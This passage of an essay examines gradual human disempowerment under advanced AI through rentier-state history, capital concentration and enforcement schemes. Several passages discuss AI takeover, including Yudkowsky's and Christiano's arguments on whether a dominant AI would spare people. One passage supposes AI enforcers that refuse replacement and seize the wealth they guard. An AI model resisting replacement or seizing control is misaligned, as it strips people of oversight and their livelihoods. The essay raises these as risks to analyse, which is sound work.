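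In their account, people could lose this influence without a coup or plot. A ministry might replace clerks with AI because it is cheaper and faster and rival countries are doing the same. Firms and families might invest less in training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make people less useful as workers even before AI takes those jobs. Companies that profit from AI could then use their money to influence the government that might have restrained them.

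Life might improve at first. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with less crime, less petty corruption and better services. Elections continue, but officials rely on AI advice that nobody can properly check. In their worst case, the state treats people as an inconvenience, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy.

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten the organisations' hold on power. Technology companies, for example, did their engineers' laundry to keep rivals from hiring them. Drago and Laine think governments will have no incentive to fund schools once education stops producing taxpayers, even if parents always want human teachers.

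They also expect competition to put generous countries at a disadvantage, because a country that taxed its AI companies heavily to pay everyone an income might fall behind one that let those companies reinvest the money. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue as a warning sign. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

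Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government could raise by taxing labour. If *s* is labour's share of national income, the maximum is

*s* / (1 + ε*s*),

again as a share of national income, where ε reflects how much the taxable amount of work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46% of national income when workers earn 60% of it, 9.5% when they earn 10%, and about 1% when they earn 1%.

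Irwin and colleagues propose to replace the lost revenue with a surcharge on the use of AI models, collected in the country where people use them. A 10% surcharge would add $1 to a $10 bill. The surcharge could keep schools and hospitals open, and poorer countries without AI companies could collect it too. But it would do less to make a government need its citizens, because if people lived on public payments and spent all of them on AI services, the government would get back only about $9 of every $100 it paid out.

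The argument is weakest on history. Kulveit and colleagues treat public schooling as a response to the state's dependence on its people, and cite research by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan. But her work suggests that governments often expanded primary schools after rebellions, to teach obedience. If so, the state needed obedient citizens more than productive ones, and a government with better means of control would have less use for schools under either explanation.

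Governments also spend a great deal on people who will never repay it, including pensioners and severely disabled people, which expected returns alone cannot explain. But most of this spending is in countries where governments still rely on workers' taxes and votes. Oil-rich states show what can happen when a government's income comes from elsewhere.

### Governments that live on oil

A rentier state is a country whose government gets most of its income from natural resources rather than from taxing its people. Kulveit et al. and Drago and Laine both use such states as their main example. Ross's 2013 review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

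Haber and Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Earlier research mostly compared countries with one another, which can mislead because bad government may itself cause dependence on oil by keeping other industries from developing. Haber and Menaldo followed the same countries over long periods, some from as early as 1800, and found no general tendency for resource income to make them less democratic. They judged that only eight of the 53 countries that relied on resources might have suffered a resource curse.

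Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using the same data. They accept that there is no strong evidence of a curse before the 1970s. But no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the two centuries of data are of little use for judging oil's effect. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democratic more than twice as often as producers, and five times as often when Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers.

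They also point out that Haber and Menaldo judged many of the 53 countries by whether they had become more democratic over time. Most had, but countries without oil had moved further toward democracy, so oil may still have slowed democratization in the countries that had it.

Andersen and Ross make the stronger case, at least for recent decades. Their result holds after they control for fixed differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year. It could still partly reflect other factors that kept the Middle East, which has many large oil producers, out of the wave of democratisation around 1990. It also concerns autocracies that failed to become democratic rather than democracies that collapsed. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

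Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and Andersen and Ross argue that oil began to protect autocrats once they controlled the money. If AI companies similarly kept most of their profits, governments might still need other taxpayers for as long as there were any. The companies, rather than governments, would then have a large income and little need for citizens.

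### Who gets a share of the oil money

Weak accountability does not always mean poverty. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor when long-serving autocrats took over in the 1970s, and both later earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the comparable figure fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept the money. Irwin and colleagues are therefore wrong to include Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

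Eibl and Hertog argue that the difference comes from fear, and that oil-rich rulers share the money when an organised movement with popular support threatens to take over the central government, as happened in Oman in the 1960s and 1970s. Separatist movements don't have this effect, because rulers usually use soldiers against them. Oil states that faced a threat to the central government had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years than other oil states. Countries without oil showed no such benefit, probably because their rulers could not afford both soldiers and schools.

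The revolution constraint applies here too, with more money available to satisfy it. Drago and Laine doubt that it would protect anyone from rulers with advanced AI, who could detect most threats early and take back their concessions later. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare to outlast the danger that produced it, because cutting a popular programme gives opponents something to unite around. Gulf governments have kept paying for half a century, which supports this view, but they have also had to consider possible new unrest. In early 2011, as revolts spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia announced more than $100 billion in new spending.

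Norway shares its oil money for different reasons. Drago and Laine report that its national fund was worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025, or more than $300,000 per person. They credit good government and quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who notes that Norway already had a stable democracy, a capable bureaucracy and little corruption when it found oil. Because Norwegians controlled their state before the money arrived, they could decide what to do with it.

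Norway is therefore the best evidence that a democracy can keep an enormous rent for everyone's benefit. It is weaker evidence about citizens whose work has lost its value, because oil made Norwegians richer while their government still depended on their work. Most of the government's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, above all from taxes on people who work and spend, and Norwegians staff the ministries, the police and the army.

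### Citizens and workers in Kuwait and Qatar

Kuwait and Qatar come closer to a society in which owners live on rents and others do the work. Citizens make up a little under a third of Kuwait's roughly 5 million people, and perhaps one in eight of Qatar's 3 million. Foreigners hold about four-fifths of the jobs in Kuwait and around 95% in Qatar. Citizens pay no income tax. They receive free schooling and health care, help with housing, and very often a well-paid government job.

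Foreign workers have far fewer rights, and hardly any can become citizens. Under the sponsorship system, a worker's right to stay in the country depends on an employer. Before hosting the 2022 football World Cup, Qatar let most workers change jobs without their employer's permission and introduced a minimum wage of about $275 a month. But foreign workers still could not form trade unions. In August 2022 the authorities detained at least 60 people who had protested about unpaid wages, and deported some of them.

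So these workers did not become members by being useful, and citizens kept their place even though they did little of the work. The economies of both countries would stop within days if the foreigners left. Yet a single worker has almost no bargaining power, because an employer can replace him with someone from another poor country. Workers are also divided by nationality and language, and their own governments want the money they send home. This is fairly encouraging for people who hope to live as rentiers among AI agents, because it shows that a small group of owners can live for decades on the work of a much larger group that gets few of the benefits.

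But the owners depend on outsiders to protect them. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it overran the country in about two days. The ruling family fled to Saudi Arabia and paid its expenses from investments abroad until a US-led coalition drove the Iraqis out. A United Nations commission later made Iraq pay $52.4 billion to people, companies and governments for their losses. Kuwaitis got their country back because powerful outsiders wanted friendly governments to control Gulf oil and did not want to let one state take over another.

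Qatar has relied on the same protector. It has long hosted the largest American air base in the Middle East, and in 2025, after an Israeli air strike on Doha, President Donald Trump signed an order promising to treat an attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States. In the terms of the natural state, both countries are rich clients. People living among AI agents might find no outside power strong enough to protect them, unless some of the agents or the companies running them had a reason to.

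Inside the two countries, citizens depend on ruling families that command the police and the army. Foreigners also do much of the police and military work, and some serve as judges. But the rulers can dismiss and deport them, so a foreign officer who disobeys risks losing his home as well as his salary. People could have similar control over AI agents only while they could reliably replace any agents that enforced the law. If those agents could refuse to be replaced, they might take the wealth they were protecting, as an army could.

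The Palestinians of Kuwait show that past usefulness gives people little protection without membership. About 400,000 lived there before Iraq invaded in 1990, many of them teachers, engineers and officials who had helped build the country over several decades. The Palestine Liberation Organization sided with Iraq, and after the war Kuwait forced most of the Palestinians out or refused to let them return. It recruited other foreigners to do their jobs.

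Citizens can also lose their status. Kuwait's elected parliament was the strongest in the Gulf until May 2024, when the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution. Over the following year, the government stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, many of them women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage. Some lost government jobs or benefits, though officials later let them keep some of these. Kuwaiti courts have generally had no power to review nationality decisions. The people who lost their citizenship had not reduced the value of the country's oil, but their rulers did not need their taxes and had just dismissed the parliament that could have objected.

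## Which people would hold the rents, and whether they would support the rest

The rulers of Kuwait and Qatar can replace any particular foreigner, but they still need people to do the work and provide armed force. A few people whose AI systems did both might need nobody else. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, asks what would then happen to everyone else.

Carvalho begins with a television cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt gradually takes over the United States. Most viewers would take the yogurt to stand for AI, but he suggests it could equally stand for the people who will own and direct AI. If engineers learn to make AI do exactly what its owners want, everyone else would depend on what those owners want, so he asks who controls the people who control AI.

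### Owners who no longer need workers

A feudal lord depended on peasants, a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith, and he lived among them under customary obligations. Carvalho thinks public schools, health care and pensions owe much to modern owners' similar dependence on workers. If AI and robots ended that dependence, owners would lose their material reason to pay for these things or for a universal basic income. Medical research might become a private benefit shared among the elite.

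The state might also find these owners hard to tax. Suppose a family's car factory earns $10 million a year, and the government collects $3 million from its profits, payroll and sales. The family then converts the factory to make robots that farm its land, cook its meals and build its houses. The factory now sells nothing and pays no wages, so the government collects nothing unless it taxes the factory or the land directly.

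One family could hardly make its own computer chips, but a larger group could. *The benevolence of the butcher* (2023) describes a hypothetical group of 10,000 people who control all automated production, trade with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. The title refers to Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence. A basic income paid by these owners would depend on their benevolence, because they would need nothing in return.

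If the 10,000 owners withdrew to their estates and ignored everyone else, other people could go on farming, building and trading as they do now. A commenter on the post points out that the owners would also have to own or steal the natural resources to stop the rest of the world from building its own AI later. The danger is greatest if the owners want the land and energy that other people depend on.

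Owners could also use AI to coerce people who still had something to lose. If a few companies supplied most of a country's mental work, they could cut it off, which Carvalho compares to launching a national strike. He adds that investors can control far more than they own. An investor who buys 51% of a $100 billion company can have it buy 51% of ten $10 billion companies, and have each of those buy 51% of ten $1 billion companies. By Carvalho's count, the investor then controls $300 billion of business with a claim to only 30% of its profits.

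Cheap AI that anyone could run would weaken this power, but owners would still not need workers, so Carvalho's argument about schools and welfare applies either way.

### A society of shareholders

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disputes the hopeful alternative, in which nearly everyone becomes a rentier and lives well on shares, pensions, land or a public fund that invests for them.

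In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that in the past, rich people's saving partly corrected the inequality it caused. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulated hammers, each hammer earned less and each worker earned more. Trammell and Patel argue that this correction ends once robots can do all the work without people, because owners can then keep adding robots without driving down the return, and capital's share of income approaches 100%.

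Wealth is already much less equal than income. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 42 for income before redistribution and 75 for wealth. If everybody's wealth were in the same index fund, the income Gini would rise to about 75 once wages had disappeared. They expect it to be closer to 95, because poorer families' wealth is mostly in houses, which don't help make chips or power robots. The highest national income Gini on record is 63, in South Africa in 2014.

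Differences in saving would then widen the gap. Suppose two families each start with $1 million and earn 20% a year. One spends half of its income and the other spends a tenth. After 30 years the first has about $17 million and the second about $143 million. Neither is poor, but the second could outbid the first for land or for a politician's attention. Rich investors also tend to earn higher returns, partly because they can buy into private companies, which held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

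People in poorer countries would have less to live on. Such countries have often grown quickly by importing machines for workers who had few, and full automation would end this advantage. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, so even owning all of them would not make up for having few machines.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a rising capital share need not reach 100%. People stop adding machines when the return no longer covers the interest they could have earned elsewhere and the value the machines lose. At 5% interest, a $100,000 robot that loses 10% of its value each year has to earn $15,000 a year. If rapid progress makes it lose 30%, the rate Trammell and Patel cite for AI chips, it has to earn $35,000. Capital's share might therefore settle at 60% or 70% of income. Albrecht adds that while workers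 still matter, a tax on capital would leave them with fewer machines and lower wages.

This is a good reason to be careful about when to raise such taxes. But workers' share of income does not measure how much the owners depend on them. A small group of technicians earning 1% of a country's income could shut the country down, while a much larger group may earn 20% from work the owners could easily do without.

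The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more basic objection in *dos capital* (2026) that Trammell and Patel assume people will still own the capital, somebody will respect their claims to it however large they grow, and a human government will still be able to collect taxes. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, who compares such claims to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Obedient AI would remove part of this problem, but ordinary shareholders would still need the people commanding it to respect their shares.

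Mowshowitz doesn't think inequality is bad in itself. He would gladly live on a thousand times his present wealth while others owned galaxies, as long as the political order was stable. That condition is hard to meet, because people who owned galaxies could probably change the political order.

### Ownership, control and access in 2026

Few Americans could live as rentiers today. In early 2026, the poorer half of households held 1.1% of company shares and mutual funds, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The next 40% held 11.6%, down from 17.2% in 1989. The richest tenth held the remaining 87% or so, and Federal Reserve figures in dollars imply that the top 1% alone held about half of the total.

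Households in the poorer half own an average of roughly $9,000 in shares. If shares became ten times as valuable and paid 4% a year, the average household in this half would receive $3,600 a year. If they became 100 times as valuable, it would receive $36,000, which would be comfortable if prices stayed the same. But this average includes families who own no shares and would receive nothing. Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans owned no shares in any form in 2022.

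Pensions spread ownership more widely. The richest 1% hold only about 12% of the money in workplace savings plans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements* (2026) and its companion series. Relatively few families own stocks directly, and the typical holding among those who do is $30,000, according to Beren's *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (2026).

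Workers' share of income has fallen too. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits came to 49.6% of US gross domestic income. The International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on course to be the first year with that share below half since records began in 1929. Work still supplies far more income than most families could get from the stock they own.

Fewer people control the leading AI companies than own them. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a little over half of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% at Meta, although other shareholders own most of both companies. A nonprofit foundation appoints the board of OpenAI's business. According to Anthropic's filing to go public, which Fortune analysed in October 2026, a trust can elect most of the board. The seven founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of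 the vote on almost everything else.

Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote. Ordinary people, such as pensioners who hold these shares, could therefore end up with most of the profits from AI but no way to defend those rents, because a handful of founders and trustees would make the decisions.

Access to the strongest models is narrower still. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October article in Lawfare,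 a publication on national security law, calls the result a licensing system in practice. The leading companies also have stronger models that only their own staff can use.

In a limited access order, a coalition decides who may form organisations and whose agreements the state will enforce. Not all of these facts fit that description. Unequal shareholding is compatible with an open access order, since anyone with the money can buy Alphabet shares and the courts protect small holdings as they do large ones. A falling labour share doesn't bar anyone from forming an organisation or having an agreement enforced either. The founders' voting power comes from company charters that any other founder could copy, although it does reduce the number of people whose agreement matters.

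US rules on private investment come a little closer, because they have long reserved most shares in private companies for people who are already wealthy or have professional qualifications. But the thresholds are public, and the rules apply equally to everyone and are meant to protect small investors from fraud.

Early access to models comes closest to limited access. Companies and officials choose the recipients individually, and the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework in early November. The ability to break into computers also adds to its holder's violence potential. Still, nobody has shown that the powerful share out this access to keep peace among themselves. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards, about two months after restricting the first one, and the best models that anyone can download are only months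 behind. The resemblance would be much stronger if the delay grew to several years and companies had to please officials to get their models approved.

### The small cost of kindness

People without shares or useful work might still live well if the owners wanted them to. World output is about $115 trillion a year, so paying each of 8.2 billion people $20,000 would cost more than the world produces. In an economy 100 times as large, the same payments would take about 1.4% of output. Mowshowitz says that support for people without leverage would be charity, whether it came from a government or a private donor, but that a very small tax could pay for it.

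A few generous owners could be enough to support everyone. Suppose 1,000 owners divide the output of the largest of these economies equally. Fourteen of them could pay for everyone by each giving a tenth of their income, provided the other 986 didn't stop them. A single ruler with the same wealth could pay just as easily, but everyone would then depend on the character of one person and his successors.

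The estimate assumes that $20,000 will still buy what it buys today, but it might buy less if the owners wanted farmland for power stations and data centres. Farming takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land, and manufactured goods would probably become very cheap to give away long before land did.

Foreign aid is a useful test of goodwill, because its recipients cannot vote in the countries that pay. In 1970 the United Nations set a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income, but aid has stayed well below that. In 2024 the main donor countries gave 0.33%, or about $212 billion, and the next year the US government closed its aid agency. Aid has saved millions of lives, so even a small share of rich countries' income can do a lot of good. But recipients could do little when a large donor stopped paying.

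Donors might give more if everyone else would otherwise die. Refusing poor countries is easier today because most of them can largely feed themselves. But Carvalho fears that rich people served by machines would rarely meet anyone else and would lose the shared identity that makes people generous. The pledges by Anthropic's founders suggest that some of the people who may become very powerful now intend to be generous, though even then the recipients would only be their clients.

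AI agents might never have had human sympathy. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent AI would not spare humanity just because doing so would take so little of its resources. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, is $77. Arnault would hardly miss that amount, but a stranger who asks him for it should not expect to get it.

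Yudkowsky is right that being rich is not in itself a reason to give. But a billionaire may refuse a stranger $77 because paying everyone who asked would soon bring requests from millions more. Many rich people would spend that amount without hesitation to prevent a massacre. The comparison between the billionaire and an AI is convincing only if the AI doesn't care at all whether people live.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks an AI that had taken over might care a little about people. In online exchanges in 2023, he argued that it would not need to love people or share most of their values, because giving even a trillionth of its concern to what existing people want might lead it to leave them enough to live on. People often show weak concern of this kind for other creatures, and AI systems learn from human writing and human feedback. In *My views on "doom"*,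 from the same year, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11%, so he thought mass death far from certain even after a takeover.

A trillionth of an AI's resources may be too little for people at first. The Earth receives about 450 trillionths of the Sun's output, so an AI that gave people a trillionth of its resources could not leave them all the Earth's sunlight until it controlled about 450 suns. An AI that expected to reach billions of stars might spare the Earth before it controlled that many. But it would have to care about people while it was still confined to one planet and wanted the same land and power as they did.

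Killing people might also gain the AI more than sunlight, since people left alone could build a rival. Besides slight kindness, the AI might have other slight preferences about people, such as mild curiosity about how they respond to pain or a mild preference for beings who are easier to satisfy. Acting on those would take few resources too. Christiano's argument gives a real reason to doubt that takeover means extinction, but much less reason to expect that people would keep their houses, shares and votes, because an AI could satisfy a slight concern for them with something like a well-run nature reserve.

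### Promises made in advance

Carvalho wants governments to act before anyone knows who will win. A senator or an AI executive may be powerful today and still end up outside the final coalition. Someone who sees an even chance of ending up inside or outside should want a guarantee that would cost members 2% of their wealth and save outsiders from destitution, because it would be very cheap insurance. Those who learn they are members will then want to stop paying, so the guarantee has to remain in force even after they turn against it.

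Giving everyone shares is the simplest method, but people can lose them. In 1992 Russia began issuing nearly every citizen a voucher that could be exchanged for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for a few dollars or put them in funds that collapsed, and a few businessmen soon controlled much of the country's oil and metal industries. When the United States settled the land claims of Alaska's native peoples in 1971, it created companies for them to own and barred shareholders from selling for 20 years. Congress later extended the ban unless shareholders voted to lift it. Trammell and Patel similarly suggest that governments may have to limit how fast people can spend their capital, because anyone who spent it all could never earn it back.

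A ban on selling protects people from bad bargains, but a legislature can still repeal it. Public funds have the same weakness. Alaska's oil fund pays every resident a yearly dividend. In 2016, during a budget crisis, the governor cut the dividend by half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that he could, because the constitution protected the fund's capital but not the payments. Alaskans could at least vote against him at the next election.

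More careful wording would have solved Alaska's problem, but it would not have ensured enforcement. South Africa's constitution includes a right of access to adequate housing. In 2000 Irene Grootboom, who had been living with her neighbours on a sports field, won a case in which the Constitutional Court found that the government had neglected people in desperate need. The court could declare what the government owed but could not build the housing itself, and Grootboom was still living in a shack when she died in 2008.

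Trammell and Patel prefer a steep tax on capital, which would keep ownership from becoming too concentrated. They think automation would make redistribution easier in one way, since governments would no longer have to worry about discouraging hard work. But owners could move their investments abroad much faster. If two countries start with equal capital and all new investment goes to the one with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much capital as the other in about a decade if capital earns 5% a year, and in less than a year if it earns 100%. The low-tax country might then become too strong for the others to punish, so countries would have to agree on the tax before the rapid growth began.

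Someone must be able to make the powerful keep any of these promises. Carvalho proposes choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose its councils, so that they would resemble the public and owe nothing to campaign donors. Companies could still lobby or bribe them once they took office. He also wants competition authorities to block mergers that concentrate political power, and democratic countries outside the United States to build their own AI systems, so that no single group could cut everyone off from AI.

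Machines might enforce a constitution better than people have. A reply to *The benevolence of the butcher* points out that capitalists also depend on other people's goodwill, because nearly all they have is legal title and an expectation that the police will back it. AI that reliably did what its designers intended could make formal authority more important. If the law put voters in charge of an automated army built to obey the law, the owners of robot factories would be no more able to defy a tax than they are now. But voters would have to check that the army would obey the law, which is much harder than inspecting a tank.

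*The benevolence of the butcher* suggests giving each citizen part of a cryptographic key, so that AI systems would need the public's consent to act. The scheme should let millions of people acting together stop an order without letting any one person bring the country to a halt. Nobody has worked out how to do this at that scale. Owners might build machines that don't need the key, and poor citizens might hand their part of it to a patron in return for an income.

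Trammell and Patel consider a harsher kind of enforcement. Even people who can't contribute to production may be able to destroy a great deal, for instance by engineering a virus, and they think a society might deliberately leave ordinary people enough of this power to give everyone a say. They compare this to going to the gym after machines have taken over heavy work. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied under the essay that viruses threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. A government that feared such attacks would also have reason to want fewer people, or to guard them more closely. This second point seems decisive, because the threat would make ordinary people dangerous to one another as well as to their rulers.

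Other members of the elite may be more useful as enforcers. Carvalho expects citizens may have to rely on rivalry between elite factions, or on one faction that sympathises with them. Governments could give those factions a reason to help by tying public wealth to theirs, much as jointly owned companies might tie people's property to that of AI agents. A company's founders could easily cancel a special class of shares that only a public fund held, but they would find it harder to cancel the fund's shares if rival companies, foreign governments and the founders' own relatives held the same class.
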